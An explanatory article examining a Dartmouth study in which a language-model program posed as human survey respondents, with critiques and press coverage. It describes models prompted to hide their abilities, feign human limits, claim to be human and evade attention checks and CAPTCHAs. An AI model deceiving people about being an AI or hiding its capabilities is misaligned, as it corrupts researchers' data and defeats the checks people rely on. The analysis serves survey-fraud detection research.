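# The Dartmouth study of AI survey respondents: how an AI passed as human in online surveys, and what that means for polls

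## What did the study claim, and how do online surveys normally keep bots out?

On 17 November 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, by Sean Westwood, an associate professor of government at Dartmouth College who studies public opinion. Westwood (2025) describes a computer program that answers online surveys while posing as a person, which he calls a synthetic respondent. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, supplies its answers. The program passed 99.8% of trials of the standard questions that researchers use to screen out bad respondents. Westwood's central claim is that survey researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". PNAS gave the paper its 2025 Cozzarelli Prize for the behavioral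 and social sciences, choosing that year's winners from more than 3,600 articles, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

### Where the respondents come from

A survey's exposure to such a program depends first on how it recruits respondents. Most online surveys use volunteers. People see a social media ad or find a website that offers rewards, and join an opt-in panel, a standing pool of members who take surveys, usually for pay. Some pollsters instead recruit visitors to a website for a single survey, a method called river sampling.

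Academics often use crowd-work sites instead. The best known is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do all kinds of small online tasks for small payments. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* that researchers have been leaving it for Prolific and CloudResearch, which have tighter quality controls, and that it stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

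Suppliers also resell respondents to one another, so a pollster may have little idea where a given person signed up. When Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, compared commercial samples for *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, one sample came about three-fifths from a single panel and the rest from three aggregators, firms that pool respondents from other sources. A company that runs both the panel and the questionnaire can watch how its members behave from start to finish. But many panels send their members to an outside survey platform such as Qualtrics, where, Westwood points out, the panel company can no longer see what they do.

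Online surveys pay little. Westwood assumes a standard survey pays $1.50, and Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for one that took people about eight minutes. But a person on an opt-in panel can take many surveys, which attracts people who want the money and don't care about the questions. Pollsters call them bogus respondents. They make no effort to answer truthfully and try to finish as fast as they can without being thrown out. Many also lie about who they are. Pew Research Center's *What are bogus respondents?* (2026) reports that they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers are short of both groups and the claim gets them into more surveys.

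A probability-based panel closes off this route. The pollster starts from a list that covers nearly the whole population, draws names or addresses at random, and invites only those. Pew draws its panel from a list of U.S. home addresses and makes first contact by post. Nobody can volunteer, and each member has one account. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* (2026), its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, compares what a cheat could earn on each kind of panel. Someone who ran five fake accounts on opt-in panels, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11, so a cheat there would make about $22. The $30,000 is hypothetical and assumes that no panel notices or limits an account that takes 200 surveys a day, but the gap would still be large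 if the true figure were much lower. Kennedy grants that Pew's panelists could use a chatbot too, since most of them also answer online. Random selection stops one person from posing as many respondents, but it doesn't guarantee that each respondent writes their own answers.

Despite all this, researchers came to rely on volunteers, mostly because the alternatives got worse or stayed expensive. Response rates to telephone polls fell to single-digit percentages as people stopped picking up, while the internet let pollsters reach millions of people quickly and cheaply, according to Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*, a reprint from The Economist. Recruiting a random sample by letter, and offering a telephone option to people who won't answer online, costs far more. By 2019, when Pew Research Center reviewed 6,872 polls that the website FiveThirtyEight used to track presidential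 approval, online opt-in polls made up more than 80% of the public polls on such questions. Academics used volunteers for much the same reasons, since crowd-work sites quickly gave psychologists with modest budgets large and fairly varied samples.

Opt-in samples are generally less accurate than probability-based panels. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* checked three samples of each type against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The two methods often give similar results on simple questions about adults as a whole, such as whether they approve of the president. Opt-in samples are less reliable for young adults and for rare behaviors, where a few percent of respondents carelessly answering yes can far exceed the true figure.

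### What the older safeguards were built to catch

Pollsters knew that unwanted respondents were getting into their surveys, and over the years they developed a set of checks to catch them. The most familiar is the attention check, a question with a known right answer. It may tell respondents to pick "strongly disagree" whatever they think, or ask about a paragraph they have just seen. Anyone who clicks without reading will probably get it wrong.

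A similar check is the trap question, which asks about something almost nobody has done. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports on a November 2024 Pew survey that asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four trap questions. Six percent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% fell for at least one trap. These questions work because bogus respondents habitually answer yes, which tends to qualify them for more surveys. Before screening, 7% of the sample had answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions. After Mercer removed everyone who had fallen for a trap, that share dropped to 1%.

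Pollsters also check how a person went through the survey. They throw out a fifteen-minute questionnaire that comes back in three minutes, because nobody could have read it in that time. They do the same with straight-lining, where a respondent picks the same option for every statement in a grid. Text boxes can also expose bogus respondents, who may enter gibberish, such as Pew Research Center's example "kljasdfjkdf", or stock phrases that have nothing to do with the question. For a time, researchers regarded text boxes as their best defense against software. A simple bot could tick boxes as well as anyone, but as *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains, they expected it to reveal itself when it had to justify an answer in words.

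The last defence is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle or background test that many websites use to tell people from software. It is the only one of these defences that tests directly for a machine, and it is still somewhat effective. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026), in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, write that CAPTCHAs substantially hinder many tools that automate a web browser, and that some AI programs stop at one and ask a human for help. A person willing to spend ten seconds helping can get the program past it.

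With that partial exception, the checks rest on the assumption that an intruder is careless or is a crude script. They flag respondents who seem not to have read the question and accept the rest. Anders and colleagues likewise say that researchers designed these safeguards to catch inattention and misunderstanding, not an opponent who adapts.

That premise was sensible at the time, because the bad respondents were mostly careless people. In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney reported that fewer than 3% of the responses they had collected on Mechanical Turk came from humans, and blamed bots for the rest. Later work cast doubt on that conclusion. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, found Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data and showed their owners pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. The Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an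 eggplant, was the answer given by 96% of them. Litman's team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found people, many with poor English, trying to earn money from surveys meant for Americans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes this work. Litman's company sells protection against survey fraud, so he has a stake in how people understand the problem, but the brinjal result is hard to explain with the bots of those years.

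These checks performed poorly even against hurried humans. Mercer cites several studies in which checks on speed and straight-lining missed most bogus respondents, and in which many attention checks also caught honest ones. So Westwood's program got past a weak defense, and one aimed at the opposite kind of respondent. A language model processes every word of a question, gives relevant answers, and would not normally claim something implausible, such as a trip to the Space Station. A programmer can also make it wait as long as a person would need to read the page.

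Some AI answers were still easy to spot in late 2024. Pew's reviewers attributed about 1% of the text answers in that November's survey to AI, some because they contained phrases like "As an AI". Mercer adds that the reviewers may have missed subtler ones.

### Three things that go by the name of AI survey fraud

News reports about the study tend to conflate three situations that differ greatly in how hard they are to bring about. *Reply to Westwood*, a short critique by Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), separates them clearly. One of its five authors works at Prolific, and another used to advise the company. PNAS rejected the critique in May 2026, and the group published it themselves. The distinctions are useful whether or not one accepts the critique's conclusions.

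Suppose a panel invites its members to take a ten-minute survey that pays $1.50. The survey asks whether the city should charge drivers to enter downtown, then asks them to explain their answer in a text box. Maria, a real member of the panel, is against the charge and ticks "oppose". She doesn't feel like writing a reason, so she asks a chatbot for two sentences and pastes them in. This AI-assisted answering makes her written explanation suspect, but the percentages for and against are still right.

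On another day Maria copies the survey's link into an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself, and goes to make dinner. She needs no special skill. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, list several products that can do this, including web browsers with a built-in agent, such as ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The agent opens the page, ticks an answer, writes a reason and submits. This time the "oppose" is a plausible answer generated by the model, perhaps for someone of Maria's age and city if she provided those details, so it isn't hers either.

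In the third situation, Maria is an invented person. Somebody has set up software to run a panel account in her name, with a made-up age and address. The software responds to the panel's invitations, takes this survey and later ones, keeps its answers consistent for months and collects the money. The same operator may be running fifty more of these accounts. Anders and colleagues, who sort the threat into much the same three levels, still called mass fraud of this kind speculative in January 2026, though they noted that others had shown it to be possible in principle.

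Westwood's demonstration belongs with the second situation, and Rothschild and colleagues object that he never tested the third. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create the accounts and then have the panel pick them for the survey. Dartmouth was less careful in its press release, *How AI can rig polls* (2025), which announced that AI can now corrupt opinion surveys "at scale". Doing so at scale would require a supply of working accounts. Silicon sampling is a separate practice, in which a company openly asks a language model what the public thinks and interviews nobody.

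The boundaries are less clear than the example suggests. Rilla and colleagues describe a continuum from a little help to full delegation, with no clear cutoff. Maria would be a difficult case for panels if she regularly handed every invitation to her agent. The definitions of Rothschild and colleagues would put her in the second group because a human passes on each link, but her account belongs to a managed panel and has a real identity and a long history behind it. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", and she would pass that check honestly. Westwood also notes that identity checks can confirm that a human starts the survey, but not that a human finishes it.

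## How was the AI respondent built, and how human were its answers?

Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that the project was mostly theoretical when he started it. He wondered whether an AI could give coherent answers to survey questions at all. To find out, he wrote a program in which one part deals with the survey page and the other decides what to answer.

### How the program answers a question

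The first part reads the page. It picks out each question with its answer options and works out whether the question calls for one choice, several choices or a typed answer. It also turns pictures and videos into written descriptions and transcripts, so the second part receives everything as text.

The second part, which Westwood calls the reasoning engine, is a language model working from a set of instructions. For the main tests he used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The program also runs with models from Anthropic or Google, or with open models on the user's own computer, as 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported.

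At the start of each survey, the program gives the model a persona with seven traits: age, gender, race, education, household income, party and state. For each question, it sends the model the persona, the question, and all the earlier questions and answers, which serve as a memory. Without them, a persona might have two children on one page and none on the next. Once the model chooses an answer, the program enters it while imitating a person's reading pace, mouse movements and typing.

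A single prompt of about 500 words instructs the model to answer as the persona would, stay consistent with its earlier answers, keep written answers short, write like someone with the persona's education, and show the limits a real person would have. It has no instructions for particular questions. Westwood refined the prompt by trial and error on questions that ask for a written answer and questions that can lead an AI to display abilities few people have. He then stopped changing it and used it for everything else, adding a line only in the experiments where he wanted to bias the answers. This guards against tuning the prompt until it happens to pass a test, but not for the two kinds of question he used to refine it, so good results on those are weaker evidence.

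### What Westwood actually ran

Each core experiment used 300 new personas, and the whole study covered 139 questions and 43,800 evaluations. Westwood repeated some tasks on nine models to check that the results weren't specific to one company's product. The models included o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Preview, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

According to the paper's methods section, Westwood saved time by collecting the main data from the reasoning engine alone, without the part of the program that imitates typing and mouse movements. The paper's figures, including the 99.8% pass rate, therefore describe how a language model answers questions given to it directly. They don't measure how well the complete program fills in a web page, or whether its typing would fool bot-detection software.

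Westwood ran the complete program on a Qualtrics survey, and the paper's supplement documents the run with screenshots and the resulting data. This is good evidence that the parts work together, but one worked example doesn't give a success rate. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Westwood's AI evades checks on mouse movements and keystrokes. The paper describes how the AI imitates these but doesn't report how often it would pass such checks. Leib Litman, the cofounder of CloudResearch, pointed out to the Association that Westwood's agent was taking Westwood's own survey, which he compared to taking money out of a piggy bank instead of a bank vault.

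Westwood's paper says that he created the personas using weighted random draws, with probabilities based on Census estimates. The main text doesn't say whether he drew each trait separately or accounted for how traits go together, and it leaves the details to the supplement. Separate draws would match the share of people with each trait but get many combinations wrong, producing too many 19-year-olds with postgraduate degrees and too many people who left school early and earn $200,000. Such combinations can also affect the answers. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a paper on AI-generated personas, cites earlier research in which unlikely pairings of traits amplified a model's biases. A few odd personas would do little harm to Westwood's argument, since some real people have unusual combinations of traits and a pollster would have no reason to reject them. They would be a bigger problem for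 anyone who treated the 300 personas as representative of the US population.

### One grandmother and 299 others

One persona was an 88-year-old woman whose profile included her age and gender but didn't mention family. When asked about children, the model answered that she had some and explained, "I'm a grandmother age 88 and I had three children". That answer went into the memory. The model was later asked how many hours she spent at her children's sporting events. To answer sensibly, it had to use the earlier answer and infer that an 88-year-old's children are adults. It answered zero and explained, "My children are grown so I don't spend time at sporting events".

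Westwood asked the model to explain its answers, but these explanations need some caution because a language model can give a sensible reason that has little to do with how it reached an answer. The answers themselves are consistent with one another, and a researcher looking at the data would see that consistency.

The Economist, in an article reprinted by Mint, mentions 6,000 profiles and describes one as an unemployed, married, born-again Christian of 39 from Bakersfield, California, who prays several times a day. The paper doesn't list religion, marital status or city among the assigned traits. The model may have added these details while answering, as it did with the grandmother's children.

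The personas' answers about family life varied with age as expected. Those under 25 reported an average of 0.19 children, those aged 35 to 44 reported 2.05, and those over 65 reported 3.06. Reported time at children's sports peaked at 3.98 hours a week among those aged 35 to 44, and everyone over 65 reported none.

These averages look reasonable, but the answers vary too little. For ages 35 to 44, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.98 to 2.12 children. Only about 50 of the 300 personas would fall in that age group if their ages match the adult population. With so few personas, the interval can be that narrow only if nearly all of them gave the same number, which must be two because the average is 2.05. Among 50 real people of that age, several would have no children and a few would have four. Similarly, nearly all the personas over 65 reported three.

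Housing also followed income. Average monthly rent rose from $591 for personas with household incomes under $15,000 to $2,154 for those with $200,000 or more. The poorest therefore spent roughly half their income or more on rent and the richest at most 13%, and poorer households in real life also spend a larger share. The number of bathrooms was plausible too, rising from an average of 1.71 in homes that cost less than $1,000 a month to 2.68 in those that cost more than $3,000. But 94.3% of personas over 65 owned their homes and none under 30 did, although many real Americans in their twenties are homeowners.

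Westwood presents these patterns as signs of a realistic persona. A model that gave every member of a group the answers typical of that group would also produce them. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found this tendency in a different set of AI respondents, which exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal.

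The steepest pattern came from a test of general knowledge, in which Westwood asked the personas to name the capitals of all 50 states. Those with a postgraduate degree got 95.5% right, and those who hadn't finished high school got 30.0%. Personas did better than average on their own state's capital, naming it correctly 90.7% of the time. The overall score was 74.8%, which Westwood calls unrealistically high for a typical person and a possible way to spot an AI. The model can presumably name all 50 capitals, so its mistakes came from the instruction to show human limits, and it still made most personas too knowledgeable.

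### Personality scales

Psychologists often measure a trait with a set of statements, some of them worded in reverse, so that a person who agrees with "I enjoy hard problems" should disagree with "I avoid having to think". A bot that ticks boxes at random will contradict itself on such a scale. Westwood gave his personas three of these scales to test whether their answers were consistent.

The usual measure of consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items, it is

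α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items ÷ variance of the total score).

If people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others, their total scores vary far more than they would if the items were unrelated, and alpha is close to 1. Alpha is near 0 for unrelated items. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7.

| Scale | What it measures | Average score | Alpha |
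|---|---|---|---|
| Need for Cognition | enjoyment of thinking | 3.51 out of 5 | 0.99 |
| Big Five (short form) | five broad personality traits | 4.42 to 6.21 out of 7 | 0.70 overall |
| Need for Chaos | wish to see the social order torn down | 1.14 out of 7 | 0.49 |

The model handled the reversed statements correctly, and Westwood's conclusion that each persona's answers were logically coherent seems right. As a group, though, the personas look odd on all three scales.

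An alpha of 0.99 is too high for human respondents. The paper that Westwood cites for Need for Cognition introduced a version with 18 statements. On a scale of that length, the unrounded figure of 0.994 implies an average correlation of about 0.9 between any two statements, so you could almost predict the other seventeen answers from any one. People are less consistent, because they misread statements or enjoy some kinds of thinking and not others. The model most likely inferred from the profile whether the person liked to think, and then answered every statement accordingly. Westwood mentions unnaturally perfect consistency as one of the flaws that might help researchers detect AI.

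The Need for Chaos scale went wrong in a different way. The model never agreed with two of the statements for any persona, and the scores were so close to the bottom of the scale that the paper's chart of them stops short of 2. Alpha depends on respondents differing from one another, so it was low even though no persona's answers were contradictory. Westwood suspects that the model's safety training, which discourages it from endorsing antisocial views, interacted with the personas. A small change to the prompt fixed the problem, but he kept the original wording and reported that result, because changing the prompt to improve a score would have defeated the purpose of locking it.

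He adds that a pacifist might plausibly reject chaos. That could explain one respondent's answers, but a group of 300 people drawn to resemble the country would include some who want chaos. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found similar gaps in its own AI respondents. None of them said that "honest" describes President Trump very well, while at least one in ten real Americans did.

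The personas scored high on two of the Big Five personality traits, averaging 6.12 out of 7 for agreeableness and 6.21 for conscientiousness. Hardly any scored below the midpoint on either. They varied more on extraversion and openness, where the averages were close to 4.4.

### Written answers

Written answers were once researchers' best hope of exposing a bot, so Westwood first checked whether his personas were repeating themselves. He used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was between 0.071 and 0.075 for each of the three political questions he examined, including one about the country's most important problem. The personas' answers varied enough that a check for duplicates would have found little.

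The style of the answers changed with the persona's education. Asked whether government should regulate the climate strictly, a Democratic persona who hadn't finished high school wrote, "I wanna help fight climate change so kids dont get sick from polution". A Democratic persona with a postgraduate degree began, "Air pollution and climate change pose serious threats". The answers also reflected other traits. A Republican persona from Missouri mentioned concern about Missouri businesses, and another, presumably older, about costs for seniors.

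A persona's education correlated with the complexity of its vocabulary at 0.50, the complexity of its sentences at 0.41, and correct capitalization at 0.23. Personas with the least education misspelled words more than three times as often as those with a college degree.

The written answers are the study's weakest evidence that the model worked anything out by itself. The prompt told it to match its writing to the persona's education, and questions that called for written answers were one of the two kinds Westwood had used to tune the prompt. So he measured how well the model follows an instruction. That may still be a serious problem for pollsters, because a fraudster can give the same instruction.

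The model also handled new information partway through a survey. Westwood gave it a description of two programs for fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. Under the first, exactly 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The model correctly chose the first when asked which program had the more certain effect. The scenario is among the best known in psychology, so it was surely in the model's training data, but the same is true of much of what academics put in their surveys.

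### No people to compare them with

None of this shows how human the answers were, because Westwood didn't ask a sample of people the same questions. The paper's only data from people are results others had already published, which he used in an experiment about guessing a researcher's hypothesis. He lists the missing comparison among the study's limitations and says he doesn't claim to reproduce the averages or the spread of opinion in a real population. He claims that the answers are plausible, which he defines narrowly as coherent enough to pass existing quality checks.

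That is a fair standard for the threat he has in mind. Researchers screen respondents one at a time, so they have no reason to suspect someone who reports two children, a plausible rent and a moderate liking for hard problems. A handful of such respondents among 1,500 real ones would be very hard to find.

Plausibility is a poor standard for judging whether the answers resemble public opinion. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that surveys answered by AI personas estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Those personas were different from Westwood's.

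The lack of a human sample also leaves open whether analysts could detect AI respondents from patterns in their answers. If nearly every AI respondent of 40 has two children, for example, that pattern could show up in a large batch of responses. Westwood calls the search for such statistical signatures a critical task for future research. Zhang and colleagues later gave 211 people a set of AI detection tests in person. This provided a human baseline for how often real people fail the tests, but not for how their opinions and family lives compare with those of Westwood's personas.

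### Which code is public

According to the October 2025 manuscript, Westwood posted the code that generates and analyzes the answers on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research materials. He held back the scripts that enter answers into Qualtrics, because their only function is to simulate a person filling in a survey and others could misuse them. Researchers can contact him about access. Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood "withholds" the code, which they say prevents anyone from independently validating his central claims.

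The criticism goes too far when applied to the paper's results. The answers about rent, children and personality, like the 99.8% figure, came from the reasoning engine, which Westwood says he posted. Zhang and colleagues extended his prompt for their own tests. The critics have a better case against the claim that the complete program can get through a live survey unnoticed. That claim depends on the withheld scripts, and outsiders have only Westwood's worked example to go on. He has a good reason for withholding the scripts, but people have to take this part of the work largely on trust as a result.

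Westwood has made a similar complaint about a study led by Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee among the critics. The study used Prolific's own AI detector and found few signs of AI agents on most survey platforms. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that nobody can verify its claims because Prolific hasn't let outside researchers use the detector.

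## Which checks did it pass, and what does 99.8% mean?

Westwood tested his program with four kinds of check: attention checks, questions about things almost nobody has done, tasks too hard for nearly everyone, and a direct question about whether the respondent is an AI. The program did well on all of them. The 99.8% is its score on the attention checks alone.

### Attention checks

Westwood used 20 attention checks from four academic papers, one of which he co-wrote. The papers came out between 2014 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Nine checks test reading comprehension, eight test whether the respondent follows an instruction, two ask for a promise to pay attention, and one is a reasoning problem.

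In a typical instruction check, a long paragraph comes before a question about the respondent's favorite color. The paragraph includes an instruction, near the end, to ignore the question and tick both red and green. Someone who skipped the paragraph will probably tick their favorite color.

Westwood gave the program each check 300 times, and ten of its 6,000 answers were wrong. All ten errors were on two of the checks, where the program still got about 98% of the answers right. The Economist, in the article that Mint reprinted, reports that the model seemed to be imitating someone who hadn't finished high school when it made these errors. The prompt told the model to show human limits, so it may have answered wrongly because it was following that instruction.

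An attention check works on people because reading takes effort, and a person earns the same $1.50 whether or not they read the paragraph. A language model always receives the whole paragraph, and developers train these models to find and follow instructions in text. Harder checks wouldn't solve the problem, and Westwood warns that they could screen out real people, particularly those with less education and non-native English speakers.

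Researchers at the polling company Morning Consult got the same result with a commercial product, Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had Operator take a survey on Qualtrics 100 times in March and April 2025, and it passed every attention check. Unlike the model in Westwood's main tests, Operator worked on real web pages, although the researchers had to step in when it got stuck on a few questions.

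Westwood's 6,000 answers came from one model with one prompt. They measure precisely how o4-mini handled these 20 questions, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one, because repeating the same questions doesn't increase the number of questions tested.

### Questions about impossible events

Pollsters also ask about things that are impossible or extremely rare, as Pew did with its question about visiting the International Space Station. Westwood calls these "trolling" questions. He took some from the process CloudResearch uses to enroll panel members and wrote others himself. His six questions asked whether respondents had:

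- visited the moon
- won election as president of the United States
- gone two weeks without sleep
- received a conviction for first-degree murder
- learned the name of every museum on Earth
- made their home in Roscoville, Alabama, a town that doesn't exist

The program answered no every time. A bot that picked yes or no at random would have only a one in 64 chance of getting all six right. A language model can do better because its training text shows that hardly anyone has been to the moon, and because it lacks the tendency to say yes that exposes bogus respondents.

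Screening with these questions can even raise the proportion of AI respondents in a survey. Suppose a sample has 950 people and 50 AIs, and that 18% of the people fall for a trap, as Mercer found in Pew's survey, while none of the AIs do. Removing everyone who fell for it would cut about 171 people, and the AI share would rise from 5% to 6%. Pollsters would still want to remove careless respondents, but they couldn't assume that the rest were human.

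### Tasks that are too hard for people

A shibboleth is a test that only members of a group can pass. For example, a survey of doctors might include a medical question to catch people who only claim to be doctors. Martherus and colleagues created what they call reverse shibboleths, tasks that are easy for an AI and nearly impossible for most people. One asks for a short program in Fortran, an old programming language that few people now know. A respondent who writes it correctly is probably an AI.

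Westwood used six such tasks, based partly on a conference talk by Martherus and two colleagues. The program declined 97.7% of the time.

| Task | Attempts in 300 trials | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a calculus problem | 35 | 88.3% |
| Answer an anatomy question | 6 | 98.0% |
| Translate into Mandarin | 1 | 99.7% |
| Quote the Constitution exactly | 0 | 100% |
| Write Fortran code | 0 | 100% |
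| Give details of Chicago's weather in 1978 | 0 | 100% |

Calculus was the AI's weakest check, accounting for 35 of the 42 attempts. These came mostly from personas with postgraduate degrees. Some real people with that much education can solve an integral, so a researcher who excluded everyone who tried would also lose a few real respondents.

Declining to answer works because a reverse shibboleth can only catch a respondent who succeeds at it. Most people can't write Fortran, so researchers have to accept "I don't know" as a human answer, and an AI can give the same answer. The AI only needs to recognize which questions most people would find too hard, and hide that it can answer them. It sometimes misjudges this. The same program that refused to quote the Constitution named about three-quarters of the state capitals, presumably because a geography quiz looks like something people can do.

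The prompt probably explains most of the program's success. When Martherus and colleagues gave Operator three reverse shibboleths, it answered two correctly every time and wrote the Fortran program in 97 of 100 surveys. They hadn't told it to pretend to be human, whereas Westwood had told his program to. He had also used reverse shibboleths, along with one other kind of question, to refine his prompt, so the 97.7% isn't a fully independent test.

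The refusals may themselves be suspicious. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon points to how uniformly the program refused certain tasks. He works for Prolific, but his point is reasonable. Among 300 real people, somebody would probably try to write out the Constitution, if only by typing "We the People" or copying the text from a website. The wording of the refusals was also fairly repetitive, with an average similarity of 0.40 to 0.62, depending on the task, compared with less than 0.08 for the program's political answers. However, short ways of saying "I don't know" are bound to resemble one another, and Westwood had no human refusals to compare with the program's.

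Gordon adds that a real attacker couldn't keep adjusting the prompt to remove such giveaways. That is true only for questions the attacker hasn't seen, since anyone can practice on those that researchers have published. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that some tests still worked, including a reverse shibboleth with several parts.

### Asking directly

Researchers can also ask respondents to reveal whether they are human or AI. Westwood did this by instructing humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. His program typed 17 every time.

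He also tried the question on other models and reports that seven of "9 other LLMs" gave the human answer. His list of nine includes o4-mini, the model he used for his main results, so "other" may be a slip. Two models didn't give the human answer, so the question might catch someone who used one of them without testing it first.

Westwood concludes that a simple prompt can get around the safeguards meant to stop a model from lying about what it is. Even without such a prompt, Operator claimed to be human in all 100 surveys in which Martherus and colleagues asked whether it was an AI or a human, including 29 it took without a persona. The question works only if respondents answer honestly, and they lose nothing by lying.

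### What the 99.8% counts

o4-mini correctly answered 5,990 of 6,000 attention-check questions, or 99.8%, using Westwood's prompt. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints the published abstract, which reports a "99.8% pass rate on 6,000 trials of standard attention checks".

An AI could therefore easily pass the attention checks in a normal survey. If a survey had four of them and the errors were independent, the program would pass all four about 99.3% of the time. Its chance of getting through the whole survey unnoticed also depends on any other checks the pollster or the panel uses.

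News reports often gave the figure a broader meaning. Thubron wrote in *This AI mimics humans so perfectly it can corrupt public opinion polls*, a report for the technology site TechSpot, that the AI convinced 99.8% of "systems" that it was human across more than 43,000 tests. This combines two unrelated numbers. The study produced 43,800 answers, but only about one in seven responded to an attention check. Many of the others were opinions or details of a persona's life, which have no right answer. The total presumably also includes the quiz on state capitals, where the program got a quarter of the answers wrong. And Westwood's main tests, which queried the model directly, didn't involve any detection systems.

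404 Media reported that the AI evaded detection 99.8% of the time. The Economist was closer to correct, writing that it passed 99.8% of the data-quality checks that survey designers commonly use, and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, uses similar wording in a review of survey fraud. But 99.8% is the share of answers that passed, and both describe it as a share of checks. The program had a perfect score on 18 of the 20 checks (90%) and a very high score on the other two.

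Dartmouth's press release changed the emphasis of the paper's conclusions. Thubron's report did too, and it also got some of the results wrong.

| Westwood's paper | Press release or news report |
|---|---|
| The program correctly answered 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check questions. | Thubron: it convinced 99.8% of "systems" in more than 43,000 tests. |
| It entered data on pages with a reCAPTCHA badge. The paper gives no pass rate. | Thubron: it made no errors on reCAPTCHA tests. |
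| Researchers can't assume that a coherent answer is human, but Westwood doesn't contend that AIs dominate survey panels. | Press release, quoting Westwood: "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people". |
| An attacker would need panel accounts, and the panel would have to select them for the survey. | Press release: AI can now corrupt opinion surveys "at scale". |

The paper's abstract is partly responsible for this misreading. It mentions logic puzzles and reverse shibboleths in the same sentence as the 99.8%, so a hurried reader could easily think the figure covers them too. The abstract also describes most current detection methods as obsolete, although Westwood's main tests covered only methods that judge respondents by their answers.

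### What Westwood didn't test

The paper lists checks on completion time among the defenses that are no longer enough. This is a reasonable prediction, but Westwood didn't test it, because he ran his main tests without the part of the program that imitates human timing.

Martherus and colleagues found that Operator passed every attention check but was easy to spot in other ways. It pasted in its written answers even when they told it to type, and all its sessions came from data-center internet addresses, with nearly identical device settings. Westwood's program types one letter at a time, and running it at home would give it an ordinary home internet address. It might well avoid those giveaways, but Westwood's paper doesn't show how often it would.

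The evidence on reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA, is also thin. Westwood reports that his program entered data on Qualtrics pages with a "protected by reCAPTCHA" badge. So reCAPTCHA didn't stop the program there, but this doesn't establish that it passed as human. The newest version, reCAPTCHA v3, usually runs in the background and gives each visit a score for how human it looks. The website's owner decides what to do with the score, so a survey can let a suspicious visitor finish and leave the researcher to notice the low score afterwards. Westwood doesn't report what scores his program received.

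Some sites use the older reCAPTCHA v2, which may ask visitors to pick out photos of a particular object. Operator could usually tick the box marked "I am not a robot", but sometimes took so long over the photos that it couldn't continue. Some companies solve these puzzles for a fee. Westwood designed his program to work with such tools but didn't use the services, because he didn't want to deal with a black market. He points out that a criminal wouldn't have that scruple. Without the services, his program was probably weaker than it could have been, and he has no results for an attacker who pays for help.

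Westwood writes that models overcome sound and video checks "with ease" and cites examples in the supplement, but the main paper gives no success rate. Operator declined a different kind of check, which asks respondents to record a video of themselves.

The biggest omission is panels' own monitoring. A panel can compare a member's behavior across many surveys and look for signs that one person is running several accounts. Gordon argues that the program passed only "the easy tests" and has publicly invited Westwood to run it against Prolific's own checks. Rothschild and colleagues raise the same objection, and they are right that the study doesn't measure how the program would do against this monitoring.

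But the easy tests are also the ones researchers can add to a questionnaire themselves. These tests may be almost the only protection for a researcher who buys respondents from a supplier with weak controls. Westwood's result matters a great deal in that situation, and much less on a panel that watches its members closely.

### Is the result a lower bound?

Westwood describes his program as a minimal proof of concept and his findings as "a lower bound on the potential threat". He argues that a government or a criminal business could build something much harder to catch.

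He has a good case on answering questions. All the models he tested were in use in 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with more capable ones. A newer model should follow the instructions in an attention check at least as well, though there was hardly any room left for improvement. The program also didn't take exceptional skill to build. Gordon describes it as the work of a team of academics, but Westwood is the paper's only author. He told a conference in July 2026 that he has no background in computer engineering, according to the Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform's *Conference Recap* (2026).

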